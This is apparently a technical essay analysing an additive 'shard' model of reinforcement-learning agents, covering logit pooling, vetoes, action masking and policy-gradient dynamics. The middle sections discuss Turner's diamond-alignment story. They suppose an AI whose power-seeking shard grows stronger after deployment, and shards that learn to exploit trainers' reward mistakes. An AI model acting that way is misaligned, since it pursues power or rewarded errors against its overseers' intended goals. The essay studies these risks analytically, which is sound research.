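Products of experts appealed to Hinton for their precision. In a model of sentences, one expert could check that the tenses agree and another that subject and verb agree in number. Each constrains the sentence only a little, but the sentence has to satisfy both. A mixture would follow one expert at a time, and could get the tenses right while ignoring number. Hinton (1999) claims in *Products of Experts* that mixing always makes distributions vaguer. That's a fair description of experts with different specialities, but a product isn't always sharper than its members. Two shards that pull equally hard towards opposite actions give each action a probability of 0.5, which is vaguer than either shard alone.

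One of Hinton's demonstrations shows how a model that adds influences this way handles unfamiliar situations. He fitted fifteen experts to points that lay in clusters on a grid, with one grid position empty. Ten experts learned bands running along one axis or the other, so that each cluster sat where two bands crossed. The other five weren't needed, and they stayed vague and did no harm. When Hinton generated 300 points from the fitted model, some landed in the empty position. The experts had learned the rows and columns separately, and a product of the two could not represent one crossing as different from the rest.

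The additive model predicts the agent's action logits in a room with two objects from its logits in the empty room and in the two rooms with one object each. The prediction is wrong if the agent does something special when it sees both objects. Otherwise, data from three rooms is enough for all four, and the fraction of rooms needed falls quickly as objects are added. Ten objects that can each be present or absent make 1,024 possible rooms, but if each object opens its own shard's gate, the empty room and the ten rooms with a single object determine the model's predictions for all of them.

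### Counting the same thing twice

When two shards favor the same action, adding their logits makes it more probable than either would alone, which is reasonable only if the shards respond to different things. Suppose one shard responds to the sight of a doughnut and another to its smell, and each gives eating a score of 2 and the other two actions 0. Either shard alone gives eating a probability of 0.79. When the agent sees and smells a doughnut, the logit for eating is 4 and the probability is 0.96.

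Adding the logits could be right if sight and smell were separate evidence that eating would go well, since log-odds from pieces of evidence add when the pieces are independent given the truth. But if smell only confirms that the doughnut in plain view is a doughnut, it adds no reason to eat, and the agent should still eat with probability 0.79. Baker had a similar worry about two doughnuts in one room raising the bids of a single shard. Here the excess comes from summing over shards, so a discount inside each gate for its own cue wouldn't remove it.

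Hinton found the same problem when combining experts trained separately. Each expert has learned to fit the data alone, so multiplying their distributions makes the combination overconfident. He therefore first raises each distribution to a fractional power, which is the same as multiplying its logits by a fraction. If the fractions sum to one, the product is a logarithmic opinion pool, an older rule for combining the forecasts of several experts. Hinton notes that pooling identical experts gains nothing, and that the benefit comes from experts disagreeing about things that don't occur in the data.

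Weights of a half would fix the doughnut case when both cues are present, since two logits of 1 together give 0.79 again. But then an agent that sees a doughnut through a window and can't smell it eats with probability 0.58. No fixed pair of weights gives the right probability both with one cue and with two. Each gate could instead open only halfway when both cues are present, but then the effect of the smell would depend on the sight, and the double difference would no longer be zero.

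Lee and colleagues also use weights that sum to one, and they prove that splitting an agent into parts that share its weight doesn't change the pool. In particular, replacing one member with two copies, each at half weight, has no effect. In the additive model, a second copy of a shard doubles its contribution. These results are compatible with their proof that any additive breakdown of a network's logits corresponds exactly to a logarithmic pool, because the members of the pool can differ from the shards. For example, two shards that each give a pair of actions scores of 2 and 0 produce the same logits as a pool, at half weight each, of two members that each give scores of 4 and 0. Alone, each member would choose the first action with probability 0.98, whereas each shard would choose it with probability 0.88. Which description is more natural depends on whether one cares about what each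 part adds to the decision or what it would do alone.

Whether agents double count depends mostly on how they were trained. Shards that learn together can adjust to each other, because the signal that strengthens one shard depends on what the whole agent already does. In Hinton's simulations, experts that started out vague and trained together ended up better than experts trained separately and then combined. The risk of double counting is greatest when two shards that learned in different situations become active in the same one.

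### Luce's axiom and the two buses

The odds between two actions depend only on those actions' logits, so adding or removing other actions doesn't change the odds as long as the gates stay the same. This property is called independence from irrelevant alternatives, and according to Rodríguez's notes on logit models, Luce derived his rule from this requirement. It comes from the softmax and would hold even if the logits weren't sums of shard contributions. The fixed odds factor comes from the sum, so an agent can have either property without the other.

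Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that people don't choose this way. *Debreu's choice model* gives an example in which someone choosing between a car and a blue bus is then also offered a red bus, identical to the blue one except for its color. If the car and the blue bus started at 0.5 each, the red bus should take half of the blue bus's share, leaving the car at 0.5 and each bus at 0.25. Luce's rule instead gives each option a third, because it keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus even.

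*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives an example with three buses of different colours and a train. A traveller who doesn't care about colour chooses any one bus over the train with probability 0.6. When all four are available, they choose each bus with probability 0.2 and the train with probability 0.4. Luce's rule fits the 0.6 if each bus has a value of 3 and the train a value of 2, but it then gives each bus a probability of 0.27 and the train only 0.18 when all four are available. McFadden's econometric models have the same problem, and econometricians have developed other models that avoid it by letting the appeal of similar options vary together.

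The equivalent for a trained agent is two actions that do the same thing, such as two buttons that both move it left. In the doughnut room, suppose the agent can eat with its left hand or its right, and the shard gives both a score of 2. The agent now eats with probability 0.88 instead of 0.79, although its shards and surroundings are the same and the second way of eating has the same effect as the first. In the room with both objects, splitting waiting into standing and sitting raises the total probability of waiting from 0.24 to 0.39.

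Gul and colleagues propose a rule that handles added buses properly. The traveller first picks an attribute, such as being a bus, with probability proportional to its value, and then picks one of the options that have it. With values of 3 for buses and 2 for trains, the traveller takes some bus with probability 0.6, however many buses there are. This is very close to Chan's toy example, in which the agent picks a shard and then acts on that shard's scores, so its overall choice probabilities are an average of the shards' probabilities. Suppose a train shard scores the train 5 and every bus 0, and a bus shard does the reverse. With one bus, adding the scores and averaging the probabilities both give the train a probability of 0.5. With two buses, averaging still gives the train 0.495, while adding gives all three options a total score of 5 and the train a probability of only a third. This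 case favours mixtures, unlike the evening example, where adding led to the compromise and averaging did not.

The objection is weaker for an agent whose set of actions never changes. An agent that has two left buttons throughout training can learn a baseline for each that is lower by log 2 (about 0.69). This halves each button's exponentiated logit, so the pair counts as one action in every context. The problem then appears only if someone changes the buttons after training. Removing one left button would halve the odds of going left rather than taking any other given action, even though the agent could still go left just as easily.

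## Can one influence veto an action?

A shard vetoes an action when it opposes the action so strongly that the agent is very unlikely to take it, whatever the other active shards favour. In the additive model, a veto requires a large negative contribution. If a shard contributes −m to one action's logit and nothing to the others, it divides that action's odds (its probability divided by the combined probability of everything else) by e^m, so a contribution of −10 divides the odds by about 22,000. In the room with only a doughnut, the agent eats with probability 0.79, or odds of 3.7. If a new shard contributed −10 to eating, the agent would eat on about one visit in 6,000.

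A shard can reduce an action's probability to exactly zero only with a hard veto, a contribution of −∞ to the action's logit. The exponential of −∞ is 0, so no finite support from other shards can raise the probability again. Any finite veto is soft. If two shards' hard vetoes together cover every action, all the exponentials are 0 and the softmax is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

In a mixture, even a hard veto by one shard only lowers an action's probability and doesn't rule it out. If the doughnut shard and the vetoing shard each have half the weight, the agent follows the doughnut shard half the time, so it still eats with probability 0.39.

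### Hard vetoes in game-playing agents

Programmers already use hard vetoes in reinforcement learning, where they are called invalid action masking. The rules of a game often forbid most actions at a given moment. An agent that plays Dota 2 chooses from 1,837,080 actions, some of which are purchases it can't currently afford. To stop the agent from choosing an illegal action, the program replaces that action's logit with a large negative number, such as −10⁸, before the softmax. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that each have a logit of 1 and so a probability of 0.25. Masking the third action lowers its probability to virtually zero and raises the other three to 0.33.

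In the additive model, a mask amounts to one shard per action. The shard's gate opens when its action is illegal, and the shard then adds −10⁸ to that action's logit and 0 to every other. Masking actually replaces the logit instead of adding to it, but a logit of 1 is negligible next to −10⁸. The gates come from the rules of the game, so the agent doesn't have to learn when to open them.

Huang and Ontañón tested masking in µRTS, a simplified strategy game in which their agents earned points by harvesting resources and carrying them back to base. At each step, the agent had to pick a map square containing a unit it could command, and usually only two squares did. With two such squares, a random pick is right one time in eight on a 4×4 map and one time in 288 on a 24×24 map. With a mask on the choice of unit and the choice of attack target, the agents averaged 40 points, the score that counted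 as solving the task, on all four map sizes.

The usual alternative to masking is to let the agent make illegal choices and subtract some reward each time. This matched masking only on the smallest map, and only with a penalty of 0.01. On the three larger maps, the agents averaged at most 1 point at every penalty Huang and Ontañón tried. Most of the penalised agents stopped making illegal choices, but they rarely found actions that earned reward. Huang and Ontañón think the largest penalty, 1 point, discouraged exploration.

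### Blocking is easier than forcing

Suppose an agent has 1,000 actions with equal logits. Dividing one action's odds by 100 takes a contribution of −4.6 to its logit, whether there are two actions or a million. Raising an action's probability from 0.1% to 99% takes +11.5, because its odds start at 1 to 999 and have to reach 99 to 1. With two actions, +4.6 would be enough, and with a million it would take +18.4.

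Adding m to an action's logit multiplies its odds by the same factor that subtracting m divides them by. Forcing an action still differs from preventing it, because a shard that forces an action has to outweigh all the alternatives combined, while one that prevents it can leave the choice among the alternatives to the rest of the agent. Forcing one action is the same as opposing all the others. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a score of 11.5 for one action has the same effect as −11.5 for each of the other 999.

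An action is harder to block when there are many ways to do it. In the earlier example, where the agent can eat the doughnut with either hand, a hard veto on using the left hand only lowers the probability of eating from 0.88 to 0.79. The shard has to lower the logit of every version of the action, and the small probabilities that remain add up. If there are 100 equally attractive ways of eating, the shard must subtract another 4.6 logits from each to keep their combined probability as low as that of a single vetoed action.

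### When the other shards override a veto

A soft veto has to be larger than the support it opposes. Suppose the baseline and the other shards put an action ahead of its only rival by S logits. A veto of size m reduces the action's log-odds against the rival to S − m, so the action remains more likely whenever S is greater than m. If five shards each favour eating by 2 logits, S is 10, and a veto of 8 leaves eating with a probability of 0.88, the same as one of those shards would produce without a veto.

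To keep the action's probability below a ceiling ε whatever the other shards favour, the veto's size, m, must be at least the largest total support they could give plus ln(1/ε). If five other shards can each add at most 2 and the ceiling is one in 1,000, m must be at least 10 + 6.9 = 16.9. If there is no limit on how strongly shards can favour an action, no finite veto can guarantee the ceiling.

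### Soft vetoes leak

An agent that samples its actions will occasionally take a vetoed action, even if the veto easily outweighs the support for it. An action that is 10 logits below a single rival has a probability of 0.000045, or about one in 22,000. If the agent faces the same choice 10,000 times independently, it has a 1 − (1 − 0.000045)^10,000, or about 36%, chance of taking the action at least once.

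| Logits below the rival | Probability per decision | At least once in 10,000 decisions | At least once in 1,000,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | almost certain | almost certain |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 36% | almost certain |
| 15 | 0.0000003 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.002% | 0.2% |

To keep the chance of any slip below 1%, the action has to be 13.8 logits behind over 10,000 decisions and 18.4 behind over a million, or about 2.3 more logits for every tenfold increase in decisions. Eating one doughnut in 22,000 opportunities won't ruin a diet, but a veto that fails that often would be a poor safeguard against an irreversible action.

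Temperature strongly affects the probability that the agent still takes a suppressed action, because it divides the gap between the logits. At a temperature of 2, a gap of 10 becomes 5, and the probability rises from one in 22,000 at a temperature of 1 to about one in 150. At a temperature of 0.5, the gap becomes 20 and the probability falls to about two in a billion. Someone who measures how often an agent breaks a rule at one temperature can't assume the same rate at another.

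A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest logit, like a sampling agent with a temperature near zero, so a soft veto either works completely or does nothing. Suppose only a doughnut is in view, and eating has a logit of 2 while the other two actions have 0. If a shard contributes −1.9 to eating, an agent that samples eats with probability 0.36 instead of 0.79, while a greedy agent still eats every time. At −2.1, the sampling agent eats with probability 0.31 and the greedy agent never does. Greedy choice therefore keeps the agent from taking a vetoed action by chance, but if some context gives an action more support than the veto can cancel, a greedy agent always takes it in that context.

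### A veto is only as reliable as its gate

The figures so far are for a fully active vetoing shard. If its gate opens only halfway, the shard subtracts 5 from the action's logit instead of 10, and the action becomes almost 150 times as likely in the two-action case.

A gate that sometimes fails to open is worse, because the veto then has no effect, whatever its size. Suppose two actions would be equally likely without the veto, and the gate fails in one of every 1,000 decisions where it should open. Even with a hard veto, the agent takes the forbidden action with a probability of at least 0.0005 per decision, or about five times in 10,000 decisions. That probability is 11 times higher than with a soft veto of 10 whose gate always opens. Past a certain point, strengthening the veto adds almost nothing, and only a more reliable gate makes it safer.

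Huang and Ontañón tested an extreme version of gate failure by evaluating agents without the mask they had trained with. The average score fell from 40 to 34 on the smallest map and to 17 on the two largest. In a game of at most 200 steps, the agents picked a square with no valid unit about 64 times on the smallest map and 150 times on the largest.

This isn't surprising, because the mask had blocked illegal actions throughout training. When the program masks an action, the training signal for that action's logit is zero, so the agent never learns directly to avoid it. The agents still learned something useful, since random picks on the largest map would have been wrong about 199 times out of 200. On every map but the smallest, they also did far better without their mask than the agents trained with penalties. Training had probably raised the logits of good moves above those of many illegal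 ones, though it didn't need to raise them above every illegal one.

A learned gate could fail if the agent meets a situation that the gate doesn't respond to. Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, imagines an AI that learns to value diamonds because its trainers reward it for approaching them and penalise it for approaching other things, such as sapphires and chairs. He expects the resulting shard to favour approaching more strongly the more clearly the agent internally represents a diamond as nearby. A veto with this kind of gate would be weaker in unusual cases than in typical ones.

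Turner raises a related worry about changes in the AI's understanding of itself. If it first believes it is a robot and then realises it is running on a server farm, its influences about being "near" diamonds might not activate properly. The same could happen to a veto on going near a cliff edge.

The shards that favour a vetoed action have gates too. Turner suggests that the diamond shard might govern the AI during training, while the contexts it meets after deployment activate a power-seeking shard more strongly. Suppose a veto of 10 opposes an action that the power-seeking shard favours by 4 during training. If that shard's gate value triples after deployment, its support rises to 12, and the action goes from 6 logits behind its rival to 2 ahead. With the veto unchanged, the probability of the action rises from 0.002 to 0.88. In Turner's story, the AI guards against this by limiting how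 active its shards can become. In the additive model, such a limit would cap the support that a soft veto has to overcome.

### Would several imperfect shards protect each other?

Vetoes came up in the discussion of Turner's diamond story because a critic thought the story had a fatal flaw. The people who reward the AI will make systematic mistakes, and the critic expected training to favour shards that exploit those mistakes over the shard Turner intended. Pope instead expected the AI to end up with many shards, each with a slightly different idea of what a diamond is.

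The critic asked why having many shards would help, and considered the possibility that each shard was a fairly intelligent agent that could veto plans. The shards would then have to bargain, and the intended shard could insist on a plan that it preferred to leaving the world as it was. The critic thought that this required too many assumptions and would work only if at least one shard matched the intended goal exactly, because otherwise some plan would probably satisfy all the shards and still be bad. If the shards had weighted votes instead of vetoes, a group of similar flawed shards could together control the agent. Turner replied that he didn't expect intelligent shards that each hold a veto.

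The additive model separates these assumptions. Blocking a plan requires no intelligence or bargaining, since a reflex with a large negative score is enough. Suppose four flawed shards each score making real diamonds 2, making convincing fakes 3 and doing nothing 0. A fifth shard, the intended one, also scores real diamonds 2 and doing nothing 0, but it can oppose fakes:

| Fifth shard's score for fakes | Total for real diamonds | Total for fakes | Probability of real diamonds |
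|---|---|---|---|
| No fifth shard | 8 | 12 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 0.12 |
| −5 | 10 | 7 | 0.95 |
| −10 | 10 | 2 | 0.9996 |

The critic is right about the first two rows, where four similar shards control the outcome. In the last two, a single shard outweighs the other four on fakes. However, the agent makes real diamonds partly because the flawed shards score them almost as high as fakes. Once fakes are ruled out, the agent picks the option with the next highest total, which could easily have been another bad plan.

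Giving every shard a veto is much harder. Suppose each shard can raise or lower a plan's logit, relative to doing nothing, by at most a fixed amount. If the limit is the same in both directions and there are at least three shards, one objector can't outweigh the others when they all support the plan as strongly as they can. Every shard can have a veto only if shards can oppose much more strongly than they support. For example, if each of five shards can add at most 1 logit or subtract at most 10, one shard objecting at full strength puts the plan at least 6 logits behind doing nothing. Turner's doubt seems reasonable for shards that push about equally hard in both directions, but the model also allows shards that can oppose much more strongly than they support.

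The critic's other condition, that one shard must match the intended goal exactly, is stronger than the model requires. Each bad plan only needs some active shard that opposes it strongly enough. For example, one shard might respond to glass as if it were diamond but strongly oppose pictures of diamonds, and another might do the reverse. Together they block both, although neither represents diamonds correctly.

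The critic also expected different shards to fail in similar ways, though, and this is a more serious problem. If five shards each miss one bad plan in ten and their mistakes are independent, all five miss the same plan one time in 100,000. If they always make the same mistakes, they all miss it one time in ten, and the extra shards add no protection. Shards that learned from the same flawed rewards are probably somewhere in between. Even with independent mistakes, a million bad plans would include about ten that no shard opposes. (Turner argues that an agent wouldn't go looking for such plans, which depends on how it plans.)

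Giving more shards a veto also blocks more good plans. If each shard wrongly vetoes one good plan in ten, independently of the others, then five shards let 59% of good plans through and twenty let through only 12%. Turner's intuition was that the more interests bargain over a decision, the more likely it is that some of them are aligned with what we want. In the additive model, having more shards makes it more likely that at least one opposes a bad plan, but the other shards can also add support for the plan, which the opposing shard must outweigh.

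Turner also argues that an influence doesn't have to be reliable in every situation to be good enough. He suggests that a person with thousands of small influences could lose one without their values going badly wrong. In the model, this holds when several shards favour the same action. If five shards each favour a good action by 2 logits over its only rival, the action has a probability of 0.99995, and losing one shard lowers this only to 0.9997. The argument doesn't hold for a veto that no other shard duplicates. If a single shard puts a bad action 10 logits behind its only rival, and the two would otherwise be tied, losing that shard raises the bad action's probability from 0.000045 to 0.5.

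The critic offered boredom as a counterexample, citing an argument that people who lost only their boredom would end up in a dystopia. Boredom fits the second case fairly well if it is the main thing that stops people from repeating one pleasant experience forever.

Turner's best example is a man who is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes angry and abusive towards his wife. If he starts out elsewhere and knows how he behaves in the home, he will avoid it. In the additive model, his kindness shard can prevent the abuse even if it is inactive inside the home, as long as it is active when he decides whether to go and opposes going strongly enough. This fails if he doesn't know how he behaves there before he arrives.

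## How does reinforcement set the strength of an influence?

We chose the shards' scores by hand in the examples so far, but in a trained agent the learning algorithm sets them. According to shard theory, reinforcement strengthens whatever led to a good outcome. In the additive model, we can write this as an equation for how much each score changes after each decision.

### The update rule

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced a family of algorithms called REINFORCE. After each decision, the algorithm changes every parameter by the product of three numbers: a step size, the reward minus a reference level, and the rate at which the log probability of the action taken increases with that parameter. Williams proved that on average these changes increase the expected reward. If the reference level is the policy's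 average reward in that context, the second number is the action's advantage, A.

To apply this to the additive model, write the log probability of the action taken, a, as

ln π(a|c) = z(a,c) − ln Σ_b exp(z(b,c))

Raising the logit of some action a′ raises the second term at the rate π(a′|c), and it raises the first term only if a′ is the action the agent took. Raising the score s_i(a′) raises that logit at the rate g_i(c). With a step size α, the change in each score is therefore

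Δs_i(a′) = α · A · g_i(c) · ([1 if a′ = a, else 0] − π(a′|c))

Williams derives the two-action version for a single network unit, with the unit's input where the gate appears here.

In the room with only a doughnut, the agent eats with probability 0.79 and leaves or waits with probability 0.11 each. If the step size is 0.1 and the action turns out 1 better than average, the doughnut shard's scores change as follows:

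| Action taken | Eat | Leave | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | +0.021 | −0.011 | −0.011 |
| Wait | −0.079 | −0.011 | +0.089 |

A success with an unlikely action changes the scores about four times as much as the same success with the usual one. Each row sums to zero apart from rounding, so training never changes a shard's average score.

A shard's scores don't change while its gate is closed. When the gate is half open, they change half as much as when it is fully open, and only half of that change reaches the logit, so the effect on behaviour is a quarter as large. Two shards whose gates always match get identical updates, so any difference between their scores must come from before training.

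When the agent is trained in context c, an action's logit in another context c′ changes in proportion to Σ_i g_i(c)·g_i(c′), with 1 added to the sum if training also adjusts the baseline. The two accounts of the doughnut agent fit its behaviour equally well, but they predict different effects of training. In the account with doughnut and thinness shards, no gate is open in both the doughnut-only room and the mirror-only room, so with a fixed baseline, a reward for eating in the first room changes nothing in the second. In the other account, the appetite shard's gate is open in both rooms, so the reward would also make the agent more likely to eat in front of a mirror. Stretching the gates changes these sums but rotating the gates doesn't, which matches what Brown and Young found for the hidden variables in their model of training.

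The gates can learn too. If the gate for a context is an adjustable number, the same derivation gives

Δg_i(c) = α · A · (s_i(a) − Σ_b π(b|c)·s_i(b))

The gate opens wider if the agent succeeds with an action that the shard scores above its average score under the policy. In the doughnut example, a successful bite opens the gate by 0.1 × (2 − 1.57), or about 0.04. *Shard Theory*, an online overview of the theory, claims that reinforcement makes a shard more likely to trigger on similar inputs, and this equation is one way to make that claim exact. A shard with a closed gate and no preferences stays that way, because the change in its gate is proportional to its preferences and the change in its preferences is proportional to its gate. From here on, we hold the gates fixed.

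### Is a shard's strength the sum of its reinforcement?

Under the rule above, an action's logit changes by α × π(a|c) × (the action's reward − the average reward), averaged over the actions the agent might take. A shard's strength is therefore not a running total of past rewards, and the logit of an action the agent rarely takes barely changes, however good the action is. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example with three actions whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. If the agent starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, the average reward is 0.149. The best action's logit then rises in proportion to 0.01 × 0.851, and the second-best action's in proportion to 0.05 × 0.751, which is more than four times as fast. Mei and colleagues prove that the agent still eventually converges on the best action.

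Learning also slows down as the agent becomes sure of itself. Take two actions that pay 1 and 0, and let p be the probability of the better one. Its log-odds grow by 2αp(1 − p) per update on average. With a step size of 0.1, this is 0.05 when p is 0.5 and 0.002 when p is 0.99. If O stands for the odds, each update adds

2α · (O / (1 + O))²

to them. Once the odds are large, the fraction is close to 1 and each update adds about 2α, so the odds grow linearly with training and the log-odds only logarithmically. Mei and colleagues prove the general version, in which the shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates and no faster.

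The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities rather than the parameters. Kakade, in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, showed that it pushes the policy toward the best action rather than just a better one. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that if every combination of context and action has its own logit, each update adds a multiple of the advantage to that logit. The logit is then its starting value plus the step size times the sum of all past advantages, so in this case strength does equal total reinforcement.

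In the task that pays 1 and 0, the two rules give very different strengths (step size 0.1, starting from even odds):

| Updates | Log-odds, plain gradient | Probability | Log-odds, natural gradient | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 2.69 | 0.94 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 1,000 | 5.24 | 0.995 | 100 | almost 1 |
| 100,000 | 9.90 | 0.99995 | 10,000 | almost 1 |

The natural gradient makes as much progress in 100 updates as the plain gradient does in about 110,000. Even so, *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that with finite step sizes and a uniform start, every action keeps some probability after any finite number of updates. Training of this kind can therefore make an action very unlikely (a soft veto) but cannot reduce its probability to zero (a hard veto).

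The sum of advantages isn't quite a sum of successes either. The better action's advantage is 1 − p, which shrinks to nothing as the agent settles on it, so its logit rises by only about 0.7 in total. The worse action's advantage approaches −1, and its logit falls without limit. Almost all of the agent's strong preference for the better action comes from reinforcement against the other one. (*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, which appears below, writes the update with each action's expected return in place of its advantage. The policy is the same, because the two differ by a constant that cancels in the softmax.)

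A separate logit for every context and action gives each context a private shard, which conflicts with shard theory. When shards are open in several contexts, a shard's change no longer equals the advantages it was present for, even under the natural gradient. Kakade proves that the update is then the set of weights that best fits the advantages, as in a regression. Suppose that one shard responds to the sight of a doughnut and another to its smell, and that eating earns 1 more reward than waiting whether the agent sees the doughnut, smells it or both. If the three cases are equally common and the agent starts undecided, the best fit gives each shard 2/3. This is too little when one cue is present and too much, 4/3, when both are.

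### Does influence grow exponentially?

The critic of Turner's diamond story expected shards that exploit the trainers' mistakes to win out, because they thought a component's weight would grow exponentially with the number of bits it correctly predicts. Exploiting even a handful of mistakes would then be enough. Turner replied that the agent isn't being trained to predict anything, and that people's values clearly don't work this way.

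The critic's claim is correct for a mixture that learns by Bayes' rule. Each component's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened, so a component that predicts one bit better than its rival doubles its relative weight, and ten such bits multiply it by 1,024. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) notes that the natural gradient has a similar form. It is the same as the multiplicative-weights rule from online learning, which multiplies each option's weight by an exponential of its payoff. But in the natural gradient the options are actions in a context, not shards. A shard's scores grow at most linearly, and only the factor by which the shard multiplies the odds grows exponentially.

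With two actions, one rewarded event under the plain gradient changes the log-odds through a given shard by 2αA(1 − p), where α is the step size, A is the advantage, and p is the probability of the action taken. This doesn't produce exponential growth. With a step size of 0.1 and an advantage of at most 1, the change is never more than 0.2, so ten mistaken rewards can multiply the odds by at most e², or about 7.4.

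A weaker version of the critic's worry still holds. Suppose the agent already approaches real diamonds with probability 0.99 and fakes with probability 0.5, and the trainers reward both. The average change per encounter is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of approaching, so an encounter with a fake changes the agent about 25 times as much as one with a real diamond. As the agent masters the correctly labelled cases, the mislabelled ones account for a growing share of the remaining learning, which strengthens any shard whose gate is open for fakes.

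### Locking in

Early luck can also decide which influence becomes strong. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, trained agents on the task with rewards of 1 and 0, using the natural gradient and a reference level of −1. Both rewards exceed that level, so whichever action the agent tries becomes more likely, even the worse one. In 100 runs of 200 updates, 5% of agents settled on the worse action at the smallest of three step sizes, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

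Using a sensible reference level prevents this, but the one that makes the updates least noisy isn't always best, even though researchers have mostly used reference levels to reduce noise. Chung and colleagues prove that with three actions, which pay 1, 0.7 and 0, the least noisy choice can lead the agent to settle on a worse action, because the reference can fall below 0.7 and the second-best action is then reinforced. With a different reference that makes the updates noisier, the agent finds the best action with probability 1. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports that using the policy's average reward as the reference, which makes the signal an advantage, also ensures that the natural gradient finds the best policy.

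The natural gradient is more vulnerable than the plain gradient because it commits to an action faster. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) analyzes how quickly the probability of taking any other action shrinks when an agent happens to take the same action at every step. Under the plain gradient, this probability falls like 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite, so the agent is certain to try another action eventually. Under the natural gradient, the probability falls faster than any power of 1/t, so its sum is finite and the agent has a positive chance of never trying another action. The natural gradient, under which strength equals total reinforcement, can therefore make a preference permanent because of early luck.

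Exploration is another remedy. Chung and colleagues prove that the agent converges to the best action if it keeps sampling every action often enough, regardless of what its current policy prefers. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) studies an algorithm that repeatedly trains on the agent's own outputs, weighted by reward. For a single softmax choice, this algorithm also converges to the best action, and under some conditions it converges faster when the data come from a different policy. Both results cover one decision with a separate logit for each action, and it's unclear how far they carry over to large networks.

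### Interference between influences

Shards can slow each other's growth even if they are never active together. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent with two contexts and two actions. The reward is 1 for the first action in the first context and for the second action in the second context, and 0 otherwise. Each action's logit is the sum of a weight for that action in the current context and a bias for that action shared by both contexts. In the additive model, the weights form two shards that never overlap, one for each context, and the biases form a baseline.

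The shared baseline alone makes the two contexts conflict. Rewarding the first action in its own context raises that action's baseline in both contexts, so the agent becomes more likely to choose it in the other context, where it is wrong. Schaul and colleagues measure this interference by the cosine of the angle between the parameter changes that learning in each context would produce. The cosine is −1/2 throughout training, where 0 would mean no interference.

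The agent can then get worse in one context while it improves in the other. If it chooses correctly with probability 0.3 in the first context and 0.1 in the second, learning raises the first probability and lowers the second. Performance in a context falls whenever p(1 − p) there is less than half its value in the other context, where p is the probability of choosing correctly. Once the agent has mastered the first context, learning there stops, and it has to learn the second while almost never picking the right action, so it almost never earns the reward that would teach it to. At probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, total reward improves over 600 times more slowly than when both are 0.5.

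In simulations by Schaul and colleagues, a fifth of the agents that started with low scores had a period when learning slowed to less than 0.00001 on their scale. With eight contexts, the agents typically learned a few at the start and then the rest one at a time, with each wait exponentially longer than the last. The problem disappeared when the contexts shared no parameters, and also when the agent learned from uniformly random actions, so that its own poor choices no longer limited its data. Schaul and colleagues add that such plateaus aren't universal in deep reinforcement learning, perhaps because common engineering practices reduce them.

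Kakade found a more extreme case in which one influence keeps the agent away from the contexts where another would learn. His agent moves between two states. Staying in the first gives a reward of 1, and staying in the second gives a reward of 2. The agent starts out spending 80% of its time in the first. The plain gradient mostly strengthens actions in the state the agent visits most, so the agent learns to stay in the first state, visits the second less, and learns about it even more slowly. At one point, the share of time in the better state fell to about one in ten million. The natural gradient weights both states equally, and it reached the best policy about ten million times faster.

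### An old shard can block a new one

Shards that are open at the same time compete more directly, because the update depends on what the whole agent already does. Suppose an agent learns to eat, which pays 1, instead of waiting, which pays 0, and the baseline stays fixed. Its sight shard gets 1,000 updates under the plain gradient. Then doughnuts begin to smell as well, and the agent gets 1,000 more updates with both cues present. How much the smell shard learns depends on whether the sight shard got there first:

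| How the smell shard trained | Its log-odds for eating | Probability of eating on smell alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 updates alone | 5.24 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 updates together with an untrained sight shard | 2.98 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 updates after the sight shard had already had 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three rows have the same number of rewarded events. In the last row, the sight shard already makes eating almost certain, so reinforcement strengthens the smell shard only a little.

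Psychologists call this effect blocking. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise came before a shock, then added a light to the noise, and found that the rats learned little about the light. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 with a model in which the strength of every cue present changes in proportion to the gap between the outcome and what all the cues together predicted. In the additive model, the corresponding gap is between 1 and the probability of the action taken. In Rescorla and Wagner's model, a new cue gains no strength once the others predict the outcome perfectly, but a softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly 1, so blocking slows the new shard's growth without stopping it.

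Blocking also depends on the learning algorithm. Under the natural gradient, the log-odds keep growing by 0.1 per update no matter how sure the agent is. The two shards have identical gates in this phase, so each would gain 0.05 per update. After 1,000 updates, the smell shard would contribute 50 to the log-odds.

An old shard can also prevent a new one from getting any more reinforcement. One participant in the shard theory discussions imagined someone who cares a lot about mathematics and takes ketamine before an evening of study. The evening is enjoyable, so reinforcement strengthens the habit a little, but the person also learns that the drug ruins their work. The older shard for studying then opposes taking it again. In the additive model, if one event adds 0.2 to the log-odds of taking the drug and the older shard, given the new knowledge, subtracts 5, the person takes it again on only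 about one evening in 120, so the new habit has few chances to grow. The same participant suggested testing this in a game that first rewards an agent for jumping high and then introduces potions that weaken its jumps but increase its total reward. A shard for jumping high should make the agent avoid the potions even after it has tried them.

### Limiting what one reward can do

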